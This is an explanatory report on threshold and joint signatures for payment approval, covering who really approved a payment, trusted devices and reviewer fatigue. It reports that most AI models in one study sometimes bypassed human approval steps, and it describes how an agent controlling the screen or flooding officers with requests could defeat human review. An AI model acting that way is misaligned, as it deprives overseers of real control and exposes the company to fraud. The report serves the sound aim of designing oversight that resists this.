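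Teams have to present a preview before they submit a full package. By late October 2026, NIST had listed 60 previews, including FROST and several other Schnorr schemes, at least seven for ECDSA, one for BLS and three for the post-quantum standard ML-DSA. NIST originally planned a deadline of 19 October for full packages, but later said it would confirm the date only after the last preview talks, which ended on 13 October. It expects to publish a first report around 2027. The call is meant to collect reference material for possible later recommendations, so no company can yet claim that its threshold signatures follow a NIST threshold standard. CFRG's FROST specification isn't a formal standard either.

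### Dividing post-quantum signatures

A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key in Schnorr, BLS, RSA and ECDSA, and dividing the key would not prevent this. NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signatures by 2035, except when combined with post-quantum ones. Porechna cites a US executive order of June 2026 that requires high-value and high-impact federal systems to switch by the end of 2031.

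ML-DSA, one of the replacements, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Mithril* (del Pino, Celi and colleagues, 2026) describes how signing begins much as it does in Schnorr's scheme. The signer commits to a random nonce and hashes the commitment with the message to get a challenge. The response is again the nonce plus the challenge times the key. But the key and the nonce consist of small numbers, and a small nonce cannot hide the key completely, so the signer checks whether the response lies within certain limits and starts again if it does not.

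This causes two problems for a group. Lagrange coefficients are usually huge, so a small share multiplied by its coefficient is no longer small. The group also has to check a sum against the limits, but nobody should see that sum until it has passed. One older method hides the large numbers with even larger random ones. According to *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), this produces signatures of about 17 kilobytes, which are roughly five times the normal size and do not fit the standard's format.

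The three ML-DSA signing proposals in NIST's list take different routes:

- **Mithril**, which Celi, del Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, describe, divides the key into pieces that stay small. Each signer can then check their own partial signature and discard it if necessary. Celi, Delerue and colleagues (2026) report that the method is practical for groups of up to six, with less than a megabyte of data per signer and less than a second per signature over a worldwide network. The limit on group size recalls Shamir's padlocks, because small pieces of this kind multiply quickly as the group grows.
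- **Quorus**, by Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues (2025), uses multi-party computation, a general technique that lets several parties calculate a result from secret inputs without revealing the inputs.
- **TALUS** works for any number of signers. Kao and Chang (2026), in *TALUS*, let them prepare suitable nonces in advance, so that they can carry out one of the checks before a message arrives.

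Kao and Chang also prove that if a threshold scheme matches the ML-DSA standard exactly and reveals the sum of the signers' nonces, an attacker can recover the key after about a billion (2³⁰) signatures. A company that signs forty payments a day would need more than 70,000 years to make that many. A server that signs a thousand messages a second would need less than two weeks, so it would have to replace its key often or use another kind of scheme.

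The field is still changing quickly. In July 2026, *Introducing Pebble* (Lapiha, 2026) announced another ML-DSA scheme, developed by the company Silence Laboratories. According to the company, the scheme draws its nonces from a different distribution to make the security analysis stronger.

Hash-based signatures such as SLH-DSA, the other main replacement, are even harder to divide because their formula has no sum for signers to split. Porechna cites a result by Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas that rules out threshold protocols that treat the hash function as a black box. The signers would have to compute the hash jointly from secret inputs, which she considers too much computation to be practical. At least one team on NIST's list, Haystack, is nevertheless proposing a threshold version.

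### Leaving the signature whole

In July 2026, Porechna proposed a "dual-gate" design that does not divide the signature. Each approver signs with an ordinary key of any type, and the group also jointly produces a number called a seal. The payment system requires both the signatures and the seal.

The approvers first create a batch of single-use slots. For each slot, they jointly generate two secret numbers, a and b, that nobody ever sees, and each approver receives a Shamir share of both. The payment system stores hashes of all these shares as commitments.

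To approve a payment, an officer's device hashes the payment and the slot number into a number v and calculates aᵢ·v + bᵢ from its two shares. It then signs this result and the two shares with the officer's ordinary key and sends everything to the payment system, which performs four checks:

1. At least k different officers have signed.
2. Their shares match the stored commitments, and their results follow from those shares.
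3. The results combine, with the usual Lagrange coefficients, into the seal a·v + b.
4. Nobody has used the slot before.

For example, let a be 5, with the shares 10, 2 and 15 used earlier, and let b be 12, with shares 6, 6 and 12. If v is 4, the officers' results modulo 17 are 12, 14 and 4. Combining them gives the seal, 3 × 12 − 3 × 14 + 4 = −2, which is 15 modulo 17. Calculating the seal directly from a and b gives 5 × 4 + 12 = 32, which is also 15 modulo 17.

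This arrangement has two main advantages. To move to post-quantum signatures, the officers only need to register new ordinary keys, and they can do so one at a time. Stealing k signing keys would also be enough to defeat separate signatures, but here the thief would still lack the shares. Porechna notes an exception to this protection, because an approval reveals the officer's shares for that slot. If k officers have approved something in a slot that the payment system has not yet marked as used, a thief with their keys can sign those shares again for a different payment. She recommends freezing such slots as soon as anyone discovers a theft.

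The protection also depends on where the officers store the signing key and the shares. If one phone holds both, a thief who takes over the phone gets both. Standard hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices for storing keys, protect only the signing key, so the company has to store the shares elsewhere.

In its simple form, the seal also leaves the verifier to enforce the k-of-n rule. The payment system calculates the seal from shares it has already checked and has no independent copy to compare it with, so anyone who can alter its code could make it accept a single approval. Porechna replies that every custody design, including threshold signatures, assumes an honest verifier. That is true where the company runs its own verifier, but a threshold signature can go to an outside bank or a public blockchain whose code the company's administrators cannot change. Her design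 works there only if the outside system adopts the new checks, or if a hardware module holds the complete master key and signs after both gates have passed, which puts the whole key back in one place.

The ongoing workload looks manageable. Porechna estimates that each of twenty members would send about 12 megabytes to prepare 10,000 slots, enough for 250 days at forty payments a day. The paper, a preprint by an employee of EternaX Labs, does not establish which existing protocol could carry out the setup securely.

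Wright, Abadi and Puthoor (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices*, use similar one-time calculations without public-key signatures. In their example, human controllers review what a fleet of search-and-rescue drones has found, and several controllers sign the order to search one area more closely. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power could forge such an order only by extraordinary luck. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, the slowest configuration took about 232 milliseconds per signer and two seconds per check. But only recipients who received secret checking material in advance can verify the signatures. This is acceptable for a drone fleet, and would be for a company with a single payment system, but an auditor who joined later could not check the old signatures.

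## What does a valid joint signature prove about who approved and what they approved?

An auditor reviewing the company's records of the $2.4 million payment will find a joint signature that passes the bank's check. The company could offer that signature as evidence for four claims: enough shares went into it, particular people used those shares, those people consented to this exact payment, and they understood it. Threshold signatures and separate signatures support the first three claims to different degrees, and neither supports the fourth.

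### Did enough shares go into the signature?

An ordinary signature scheme is secure if nobody can produce a valid signature on a message that the key's owner never signed. With a threshold signature, it is less obvious what "never signed" means. Suppose the rule is 3-of-5, and a thief controls the workflow service and holder 5's phone. Holder 1 honestly sends a partial signature on a payment, and nobody else does. If the thief can now complete the signature, the company would say the scheme has failed. But until recently, most security proofs used a definition that would not count this as a failure, because one honest holder did sign the message.

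Bellare, Crites and colleagues (2022), in *Better than Advertised Security for Non-interactive Threshold Signatures*, replaced this definition with five levels. At each level, a valid signature must be infeasible to produce unless a certain condition holds. A signing request here means the message, the list of signers and their nonce commitments. With holder 5 compromised, the conditions for a 3-of-5 rule are:

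| Level | Nobody can produce a valid signature on the payment unless |
|---|---|
| 0 | at least one honest officer signed the payment |
| 1 | at least two honest officers signed the payment, possibly in answer to different requests |
| 2 | at least two honest officers answered the same request |
| 3 | the same as level 2, and every honest officer on the request's list answered it, except any whose nonce commitments were fakes |
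| 4 | the same as level 2, and every honest officer on the request's list answered it |

The "two" in the table is k minus the number of compromised holders, so only level 1 and above guarantee that enough shares went into a signature. Bellare and colleagues point out that servers in a wallet system usually inspect a transaction before they sign it, and that level 0 does not guarantee that enough of them inspected it.

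Even at level 4, the thief's share counts towards k. A thief who controls three holders can sign anything, and no definition counts the result as a forgery. Porechna's security definition for her dual-gate design has the same limit, since it doesn't count an approval as forged if the attacker has compromised k members.

For a small group, the difference between levels 0 and 1 matters little. Bellare and colleagues prove that a scheme at level 0 also reaches level 1, but with a weaker bound on the attacker's chance of success. The bound grows by a factor equal to the number of ways to choose k − 1 of the n holders, because an attacker who needs help from honest holders could instead guess which holders those will be and compromise them at the start. That factor is 10 for a 3-of-5 rule and about 6 × 10²⁶ for 67-of-100.

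Threshold BLS reaches level 1. The original FROST, which gives each signer a separate binding factor as CFRG's specification does, reaches level 3. FROST2, a faster version with one binding factor shared by all signers, reaches only level 2. These results assume a trusted dealer created the key. According to *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), if the holders generate the key themselves, the proofs for both versions of FROST establish only level 0, and hence level 1 with the weaker bound.

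The upper levels matter if the company keeps signing requests as records of who took part. In FROST2, a dishonest coordinator can obtain a valid signature even though an honest officer on the list never answered. In the original FROST, the coordinator must also fake nonce commitments in that officer's name. Either way, an auditor who reads the request could blame an officer who signed nothing. Bellare and colleagues prevent this by having all holders sign their commitments with an ordinary key and refuse any request with unsigned ones. Wang and colleagues propose a version of FROST2 that authenticates the commitments with the existing shares and nonces, so holders need no extra keys.

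Cremers, Peltonen and Zhao (2024), in *An Extended Hierarchy of Security Notions for Threshold Signature Schemes*, found that level 4 as first defined does not imply level 3, so they strengthened the definition of level 4. They also built a method for searching a larger protocol for attacks that its signature scheme's security level allows. The method is useful because Bellare and colleagues say it is unclear which applications need which level. For joint approval, level 1 seems to be the minimum a company should accept.

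Separate signatures avoid most of this difficulty, because producing valid signatures under k different keys requires all k keys. The remaining risk is in the code that counts the signatures.

### Why a threshold signature does not name its signers

The toy FROST signature consisted of R = 23 and s = 14. Holders 1, 2 and 3 made it with nonces that added up to 11, and their weighted shares contributed 3, modulo 17. If holders 1, 4 and 5 had signed instead, their weighted shares would have contributed 10, 2 and 8, which add up to 20, or 3 modulo 17. With nonces that added up to 11, they would have produced the same signature. Since the nonces are random, a total of 11 is equally likely for either group, so the bank cannot tell which group signed.

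Poelstra (2015), in *Efficient Accountable Multisignatures*, calls such signatures signer indistinguishable. He adds that they also look the same as single-signer signatures to anyone who does not know how the key was set up. This also affects the claim about shares, because an auditor could not tell if a dealer had kept a copy of the key and signed alone.

The coordinator logs which holders answered, but that log is as easy to alter as the "approved" field in the workflow database. To keep reliable evidence of who signed, the company needs a record that the officers have authenticated with their own keys.

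In *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures*, Micali, Ohta and Reyzin (2001) designed a joint signature that any subgroup of the possible signers can produce and that proves to any verifier who signed. Each member has an ordinary key pair. The signature comes with a list of its signers, and the verifier combines their public keys into the key used to check the signature. Changing a name on the list changes that key, so the check fails.

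Without safeguards in key generation, a dishonest officer could calculate a public key that cancels out the treasurer's when the verifier combines them, and then sign for both. Micali and colleagues included key generation in their security model, unlike earlier work on multisignatures. Their construction also requires the verifier to count the names, so an administrator may be able to lower k, as with separate signatures.

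A company may want this record for itself without showing outsiders who approves its payments. Boneh and Komlo's *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* proposes signatures that reveal nothing about the signers to the public but let the holder of a secret tracing key identify them. The company could give that key to its auditor. The company would have to protect the key from theft, which would let the thief identify the signers, and from loss, which would leave the signatures untraceable.

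Boneh, Partap and Rotem report in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* that financial institutions widely use schemes whose signatures identify the signers. These schemes are somewhat less convenient than ones that produce ordinary-looking signatures, because the verifier has to support a new format. If the bank accepts only ordinary signatures, the company can send it a threshold signature and keep the officers' separate signatures in its own records.

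*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) uses a separate record for each person's part in a joint approval. One person issues a signed token, and another issues a second token that refers to it. An auditor checks each token individually. But the names are only as reliable as the keys used to sign the tokens. If the company's server issues both tokens, they show only that the server recorded two approvals.

### Which people are behind the keys?

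Separate signatures identify keys, so the company still has to connect the keys to people. Schrock's quorum draft of September 2026 sets out the checks this requires. It is an individual draft from one company, EMILIA Protocol, and is not a standard. EMILIA Protocol's three reference verifiers, written in different programming languages, give the same results on its test cases, but Schrock says this only checks consistency because one team wrote them all.

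For the supplier payment, the main checks are:

1. **Valid signatures.** Each officer signs with WebAuthn, a web standard for keys held on a user's device. The device signs the hash of a record that contains the action digest, the approver's name and the hash of the approval policy. It must also report that it verified the user, for example with a PIN or fingerprint.
2. **Action binding.** The digest in every record must match the payment that is about to go out. A signature on last month's payment to the same supplier does not count.
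3. **Admitted roles.** The officer and their role must appear together on the list for this action. A genuine signature from an employee who is not on the list fails.
4. **Distinct humans.** Two approvals may not carry the same approver's name, and none may carry the name of whoever started the request.
5. **Distinct keys.** Two approvals may not come from the same key. A phone that someone enrolled for both the controller and the treasurer therefore cannot fill two places. This check applies even if the policy switches off the one before it.
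6. **Threshold.** At least k approvals must be present.

The draft also has checks on the order and timing of approvals.

These checks are reliable only if the verifier uses the right policy and list of approvers. An attacker who supplied both could send one genuine signature with a policy that requires only one. Schrock therefore tells verifiers to get the policy from an authenticated source that is independent of the approvals.

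The "distinct humans" check only compares names in a directory, so someone who enrols under two names with two phones passes every check. Schrock leaves that problem to whoever runs enrolment and forbids implementers from calling the scheme collusion-proof. If k officers conspire, the signatures cannot stop them but do record who took part.

The draft also lets officers sign a refusal, and a refused request can never be approved. Threshold signatures have no equivalent, so they leave no record of a refusal.

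Schrock's warning about secrets rebuilt from shares follows from these checks. A rebuilt secret does not show that different people reviewed the action unless every holder also completes the signing procedure. A threshold signature is better evidence, but a server that holds a share can still produce a partial signature with no one present.

A successful check on an officer's own device may not prove that the officer approved a payment. *What proof of human presence must mean*, an opinion piece by Gervais, a consultant, distinguishes several things that products tend to call "human approval". WebAuthn's test of user presence only needs an interaction, typically a touch. Its test of user verification may involve a PIN, a password or a biometric, and the result does not identify which. A front-facing camera can recognise the treasurer's face while she is doing something else, so NIST requires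 a deliberate act, such as tapping a button, when a system uses face recognition to log people in. Intending to log in is also not the same as approving a payment.

### Did they sign what they saw?

Both kinds of joint signature tie the approvers' keys to one exact message. But the officers can't recognise a payment from its digest, so they read the payment on a screen and rely on software to ensure that their devices sign the same one. If the agent that proposed the payment also controls the screen, it can display the $2.4 million payment to the supplier and ask for signatures on a different one.

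Thieves used a deception of this kind in February 2025, when they stole cryptocurrency worth more than a billion dollars from the exchange Bybit. The wallet required separate signatures from several people. According to Bybit, the signers saw what looked like a routine transfer but signed a transaction that changed the code controlling the wallet. Safe, which supplied the wallet software, said the attackers had compromised a developer's machine and used it to submit a disguised transaction.

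The wallet had enough valid signatures, from the right people, on the exact transaction it carried out. A single compromised interface could mislead everyone who relied on it, so raising the threshold k would have helped only if one of the extra signers had checked the transaction another way.

Schrock considers a related attack in which a dishonest workflow service shows each approver a different version of the request. He recommends that verifiers expose differences between the signed records and that later approvers see what earlier ones decided. This helps when approvers are shown different versions, but not when they are all shown the same false one.

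Gervais argues that the approval screen should take its details from the same structured record that the executor will enforce. The agent may explain why it recommends a payment, but it should not write the line that names the recipient. He cites as a precedent the European rules for remote electronic payments, which require that the payer be made aware of the amount and the payee, and that the authentication code become invalid if either changes.

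A signature over the agent's own summary does not offer this protection. Dalugoda's tokens contain a readable description of each action, and he acknowledges that the protocol cannot detect a misleading description in a genuine entry.

### What a trusted device has to do

In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) worked out when moving the approval to a separate device is enough. The name stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", meaning human approval that an agent cannot remove. Their model has one person, a computer that the agent fully controls and a service that carries out approved actions. A protocol must accept an honest person's approval and must never accept an approval that the person did not give.

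The paper first proves that no protocol can do both if everything between the person and the service passes through the agent's computer. The agent reads everything the person sees and can send anything the person could send, so it can work out what the person would have sent to approve a payment and send that itself. A password does not help, because the agent sees it when the person sets it up or types it in.

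A trusted device outside the agent's control is therefore necessary, but the paper's other main theorem shows that it is not sufficient. A secure protocol exists if and only if the device has a protected connection on both sides:

- **With the person:** either the device can show the person something that the agent cannot read, or the person can tell the device something that the agent cannot forge.
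- **With the service:** either the service can send the device something that the agent cannot read, or the device can send the service something that the agent cannot forge.

When an officer approves a payment by pressing the button on a security key with no screen, the agent's computer decides which payment is approved. Adding a screen that the agent cannot alter solves this. Another solution is a screen that the agent cannot read, which shows the payment with a random code. The officer types the code into the computer only if the payment is right, and the agent cannot guess the code.

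When the treasurer enrols a new device with the service, the agent can also intercept the device's public key and send its own instead. The agent can then approve payments as the treasurer. To prevent this, the device needs attestation, a certificate traceable to its manufacturer or operating-system vendor that shows the key was created inside a genuine device.

Breckenridge and colleagues also consider officers who want the agent to approve on their behalf, perhaps to save time or to blame it later. In that case, the certificate must also show that nobody can copy the key out of the device. A key that its owner can restore from a written recovery phrase does not qualify, because the owner could give the phrase to the agent.

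Few existing products meet these conditions. The researchers found only three suitable hardware devices besides their own phone app, Countersign, and two of the three would need purpose-built software. Codes sent by text message or email do not qualify, and neither do the authenticator apps they examined. In their experiments, most of the AI models sometimes bypassed a human approval step when they had the means to. Countersign asks for a fingerprint or face scan for every approval, but it depends on the phone's operating system to display the right request. On an iPhone, the service cannot detect tampering with that system.

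A security key with a fingerprint reader but no screen can produce a signature that passes all of Schrock's checks, even though the officer still has to trust the computer to display the right payment.

The theorems assume that the service is honest, does exactly what the person approved, and already knows which person has which device. They also assume that the agent cannot physically touch the device, break the cryptography or guess secret codes. The model covers one person with one device, so a company with a k-of-n rule would have to apply it to each approver separately.

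Threshold signatures would make that harder. The bank sees a single public key and cannot tell what kind of device holds each share, so the company would have to check the devices when it creates the shares. Attestation also covers only keys that a device generated itself, so it excludes shares from a dealer. A company could avoid both problems by having each device also sign the approval with its own attested key.

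### Did they understand what they approved?

A signature from a suitable device can show that a treasurer saw a payment and pressed "approve", but not whether she checked the account number against the contract. Breckenridge and colleagues leave inattentive approval out of their model, and Gervais accepts that even a well-designed process cannot prove that approvers understood what they approved or acted without coercion.

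In one version of Schrock's scheme, each approver signs a hash of the previous approver's completed signature. This proves that the earlier signature existed before the later one. But Schrock notes that it does not prove that the later approver looked at the earlier signature, let alone understood the action.

Schrock suggests recording when each officer received the request, first opened it and approved it. If the treasurer approved a $2.4 million payment two seconds after opening it, she almost certainly did not review it, and the company may discount her approval. A gap of ten minutes proves much less, because the request may have just stayed open on her screen. The times come from the workflow service, so Schrock recommends treating them as sceptically as any other data from its operator unless the operator signs them. A signature would show only that nobody had changed the times since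 they were signed.

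## How many approvals should be required, and do more reviewers catch more mistakes?

If a signature cannot show that the treasurer checked a payment, the company might require more signatures in the hope that at least one officer checked it properly. Raising k makes it harder for thieves and conspirators to reach the threshold. Whether it also catches more mistakes depends on how the officers behave, and the evidence on that is less encouraging.

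### Who can act and who can block

Under a k-of-n rule, any k holders who conspire, or a thief who controls k keys, can approve anything. Nothing can be approved if n − k + 1 holders refuse, fall ill or lose their keys, because only k − 1 others remain.

| Rule | Holders who can act together | Holders who can block |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
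| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 |

When a decision needs approval from k of n reviewers, k reviewers can collude to approve a bad decision, and n − k + 1 can block a good one by withholding approval. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so in a group of fixed size, each increase of one in k means that collusion takes one more person and blocking takes one fewer. Only a larger group can raise both numbers. Shamir's recommendation of n = 2k − 1 makes them equal.

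The harm from blocking depends on what the holders control. If two of the three officers are on a plane, the supplier waits for its money, but if too many holders lose their shares of a decryption key, nobody can ever read the data.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body for cryptographers, lost an election result this way (IACR, 2025). It ran the vote on Helios, an electronic voting system, and gave three trustees one part each of the key material for decrypting the result. It required all three parts (k = n = 3) so that no two trustees could collude to determine the outcome or see individual votes. Then one trustee irretrievably lost their private key. The other two had already uploaded their contributions, but Helios could not decrypt the result without the third. The association voided the election and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December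 with the same candidates. It also announced a written procedure for trustees and a move to a 2-of-3 rule.

Suppose each trustee has a 1% chance of losing their key, independently of the others. A 3-of-3 rule then fails in 3% of elections, while a 2-of-3 rule fails in only 0.03%, but two dishonest trustees could read members' votes. With a 3-of-5 rule, reading the votes would again take three trustees, and the election would survive two lost keys.

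### When an AI agent holds one of the keys

A k-of-n threshold counts a program's signature the same as a person's. If m of the n holders are programs, all m might sign a harmful payment, so requiring k signatures guarantees only that at least k − m people approved it. A company that wants at least h people to approve every payment therefore needs k ≥ m + h.

*Human approval for AI agent actions*, by Safe, the company whose wallet software Bybit used, describes such a mixed group. An AI agent proposes blockchain transactions and is also one of the signers. Safe recommends a 2-of-3, 3-of-5 or 5-of-7 rule, with a threshold of at least two so that at least one human has to approve. It also advises having more signers than the threshold, in case someone loses a key.

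With m = 1, the three rules guarantee one, two and four human signers, respectively. The 2-of-3 version therefore needs two signatures but is not a two-person rule. In Safe's code example, the agent signs each transaction it proposes, and either of the two human signers can then complete it alone.

When the agent is offline, or its operator has switched it off after an incident, the people can still act if n − m ≥ k. Under Safe's 2-of-3 rule, both people must then approve, so losing one human key would lock the account until the agent was available again. A company that wants at least two people to approve every payment, and wants to be able to keep paying after losing both the agent and one human key, needs at least a 3-of-5 rule. A rule that names roles could require human approvals directly, but a rule that only counts approvals has to set k high enough to guarantee them.

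Under the 2-of-3 rule, the agent's key alone cannot execute a malicious transaction, but the transaction still reaches the human signers, and only one of them has to approve it. Safe's claim that nobody can compromise the account by persuading the agent to execute a malicious transaction therefore holds only if no human signer approves it.

### What independent reviewers would catch

Let q be the probability that one reviewer approves a harmful payment. If all n reviewers see the payment and decide independently, the probability that at least k of them approve it is

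P = the sum of C(n, j) × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ for every j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n.

With q = 0.2 and a 2-of-3 rule, exactly two reviewers can approve in three ways, each with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. All three approve with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The harmful payment therefore passes with probability 3 × 0.032 + 0.008 = 0.104.

The same formula works for sound payments. The table is based on the assumption that each reviewer approves a sound payment with probability 0.9. The last column is for reviewers who are not independent and who all share a single judgement half the time.

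| Rule | Sound payment passes | Harmful payment passes | Harmful payment passes, judgement shared half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 2-of-2 | 81% | 4% | 12% |
| 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| 3-of-5 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| 2-of-5 | 99.95% | 26.3% | 23.1% |

The 2-of-2 rule stops more harmful payments than the other rules, but it also rejects almost a fifth of the sound ones. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 stops more harmful payments and rejects fewer sound ones, but takes up two more people's time.

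The last row shows an easy mistake to make. A company with a 2-of-3 rule might add two officers to cover holidays but leave k at 2. If every request then goes to all five, or the agent can keep asking until two people agree, a harmful payment passes more often than it would with a single reviewer.

The agent's signature in Safe's setup has a similar effect. If the agent signs everything it proposes, a 2-of-3 rule leaves two people, either of whom can complete the transaction. A harmful transaction then passes 36% of the time. A 3-of-5 rule effectively requires two of four people, and harmful transactions pass 18.1% of the time. A 5-of-7 rule requires four of six, which lowers the rate to 1.7%.

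Shared judgement weakens every rule that would otherwise improve on a single reviewer. Under 2-of-3, the three officers let through 20% of harmful payments in the half of cases where they share a judgement and 10.4% in the other half, for an average of 15.2%. Adding more reviewers cannot bring this average below 10%, because the whole group still lets through a fifth of harmful payments when its judgement is shared. The officers might share a judgement because they all read the same persuasive explanation from the agent or look at the same false screen, as the Bybit signers did. Two automated approvers built on the same AI model may also make the same mistakes.

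The values 0.2 and 0.9 are only illustrations. We can learn how second checks work in practice from hospitals, where two nurses often have to agree before a patient receives a medicine.

### What hospitals have learned about second checks

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020) is an observational study of 298 nurses who gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a paediatric hospital. The observers distinguished independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the first nurse shares information that may influence the second. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

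The hospital's policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses carried out a full check for 93.5% of them, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. Among all the doses that required a double check, double-checking had no significant association with errors. The odds ratio was 0.89, where 1 means no difference, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21.

Nurses could choose whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, and they did so for 416. Errors were less likely for the doses they chose to check (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). People may check more carefully when they have a reason to, or the nurses who ask for a second check may be more careful anyway. These explanations are hard to separate in an observational study.

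The study is strong evidence that a hospital can have nearly full compliance and gain little from it. It included only 36 independent checks, too few to tell whether such checks work.

In an earlier review, *Double checking the administration of medicines*, Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012) described the evidence as limited. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found thirteen studies, three of them of good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no association, and the third reported only how often staff followed the policy. None of the thirteen measured changes in harm to patients. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should keep using independent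 checks judiciously. That seems fair, since a lack of good studies doesn't show that the checks do nothing.

Simulations show in more detail how a second check fails. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, a double check could still have caught 29 errors that staff made while ordering or preparing drugs, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error. In the other 15, their check left that step out.

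*Opioid Room of Horrors* tested staff on a simulated task that contained eight errors and hazards. Participants found or avoided a median of six, but completed a median of only one of the seven items in the double check. The item they completed most often was checking the dose with a colleague, which fewer than half did.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed fourteen studies of why nurses skip double-checks or do them less thoroughly. The reasons included interruptions, time pressure, the lack of an available colleague and a belief that the risk was low. They also note that each checker may leave responsibility to the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work. A junior accountant may similarly hesitate to question a payment that the treasurer has already signed.

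### Why more reviewers can mean less review

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards might produce less security. He gave three reasons, which also apply to approvals:

- **Common-mode error:** one cause can defeat several safeguards at once, as a false approval screen does.
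- **Social shirking:** people put in less effort when they expect others to do the work.
- **Overcompensation:** people take more risks because they feel protected. For example, a company might raise its agent's spending limit because three officers now check the payments.

Shirking can cancel the benefit of a larger group. Suppose an officer who reviews alone misses 20% of harmful payments. A 2-of-3 group does no better than that officer if each member's miss rate rises to about 29%, and a 3-of-5 group does no better if it rises to about 33%. Most of the gain would disappear if each member caught seven bad payments in ten instead of eight.

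A company can use this argument to decide what to watch for, but the argument doesn't establish that extra reviewers usually do harm. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is plausible, but measuring its strength among real approvers requires observing them.

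### How people review requests from AI agents

Recent research on AI agents has mostly studied one person approving an agent's actions, whereas a k-of-n rule combines several people's approvals. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some of the agent's actions went beyond its task. When such an action appeared in a permission prompt, participants approved it 40.3% of the time in the human-in-the-loop condition and 46.1% of the time in a condition labelled AUTO. Participants who had written their own permission policies approved 66.8% of such actions, but that figure covers only the actions that their policies referred back to them, so it does not show that writing a policy makes people more permissive. The analysis was also exploratory.

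If three independent reviewers each approved 40.3% of harmful actions, a 2-of-3 rule would let through 35.6%, only slightly fewer than a single reviewer. If each approved 66.8%, the rule would let through 74.3%. When each reviewer is more likely to miss a problem than to catch it, adding reviewers makes the majority more likely to miss it too. The participants were not finance officers reviewing large payments, who might do much better. But a company that has never measured its officers has no basis for assuming that they would approve 20% of harmful actions.

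Many people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not describe what the action would do. Because every report involves damage, they cannot be used to estimate how often prompts prevent it.

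This problem is usually called approval fatigue. People who see many harmless requests get used to approving them and stop reading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, in responses to a US government consultation, both identified it as a core vulnerability. It also describes Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers, or to show them harmless-looking summaries that exploit automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. For example, a manipulated agent could ask the officers to approve dozens of genuine small payments before the fraudulent one. If all three officers receive the same stream of requests, they will tire together, and their mistakes will no longer be independent.

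### Fewer requests, reviewed more carefully

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. It compares a guard that refers five actions to a person with one that refers hundreds. By the three-hundredth request, the reviewer is inclined to keep clicking "approve", so the guard that refers more actions can be less safe.

Suppose a filter refers only a few payments to an officer, but these include 90% of the harmful ones. The officer is alert and misses 20% of the harmful payments referred. In total, 10% + 90% × 20% = 28% of harmful payments get through. Without the filter, the officer has to review every payment, and fewer harmful ones get through only if the officer misses less than 28% of them. The company therefore has to measure both the filter's quality and how well the officer stays alert when reviewing every payment.

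Schrock requires rules for joint approval to cover only rare actions with serious consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft has likewise argued for sending people only higher-impact or uncertain actions. The hospital study gives an idea of how much time broader review would take. Each double check averaged 6.4 minutes, and at that pace, forty payments a day would occupy every reviewer for more than four hours.

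Past approvals are a poor guide to which approval requests the company can safely drop. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A system that treated those approvals as evidence that the officers trusted a certain kind of payment might remove a check that had already stopped working. The paper suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be reversed, which would help people decide where to focus.

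The workflow service could also help keep the officers' judgments independent by sending each officer the payment and the contract, but not the other officers' decisions or comments. This conflicts with Schrock's advice to show later approvers the earlier decisions. A company could reconcile the two by having each officer record a provisional answer, then see the others' decisions before signing.

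*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks to limit fatigue, choosing reviewers with the expertise to judge the output, and excluding anyone who benefits from an approval. For example, a sales manager whose bonus depends on a deal should not approve its payments.

### Measuring whether the reviewers work

Besides review times, Schrock recommends tracking how often people in each role refuse. A low refusal rate is hard to interpret, though. If the treasurer has approved a thousand payments in a row, the agent may have made no mistakes, or she may have stopped reading.

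Planted errors can distinguish these two cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests inserting known errors into an agent's output and counting how many the user catches. The company could occasionally send the officers a payment with a wrong account number. The share of these tests that an officer approves estimates q.

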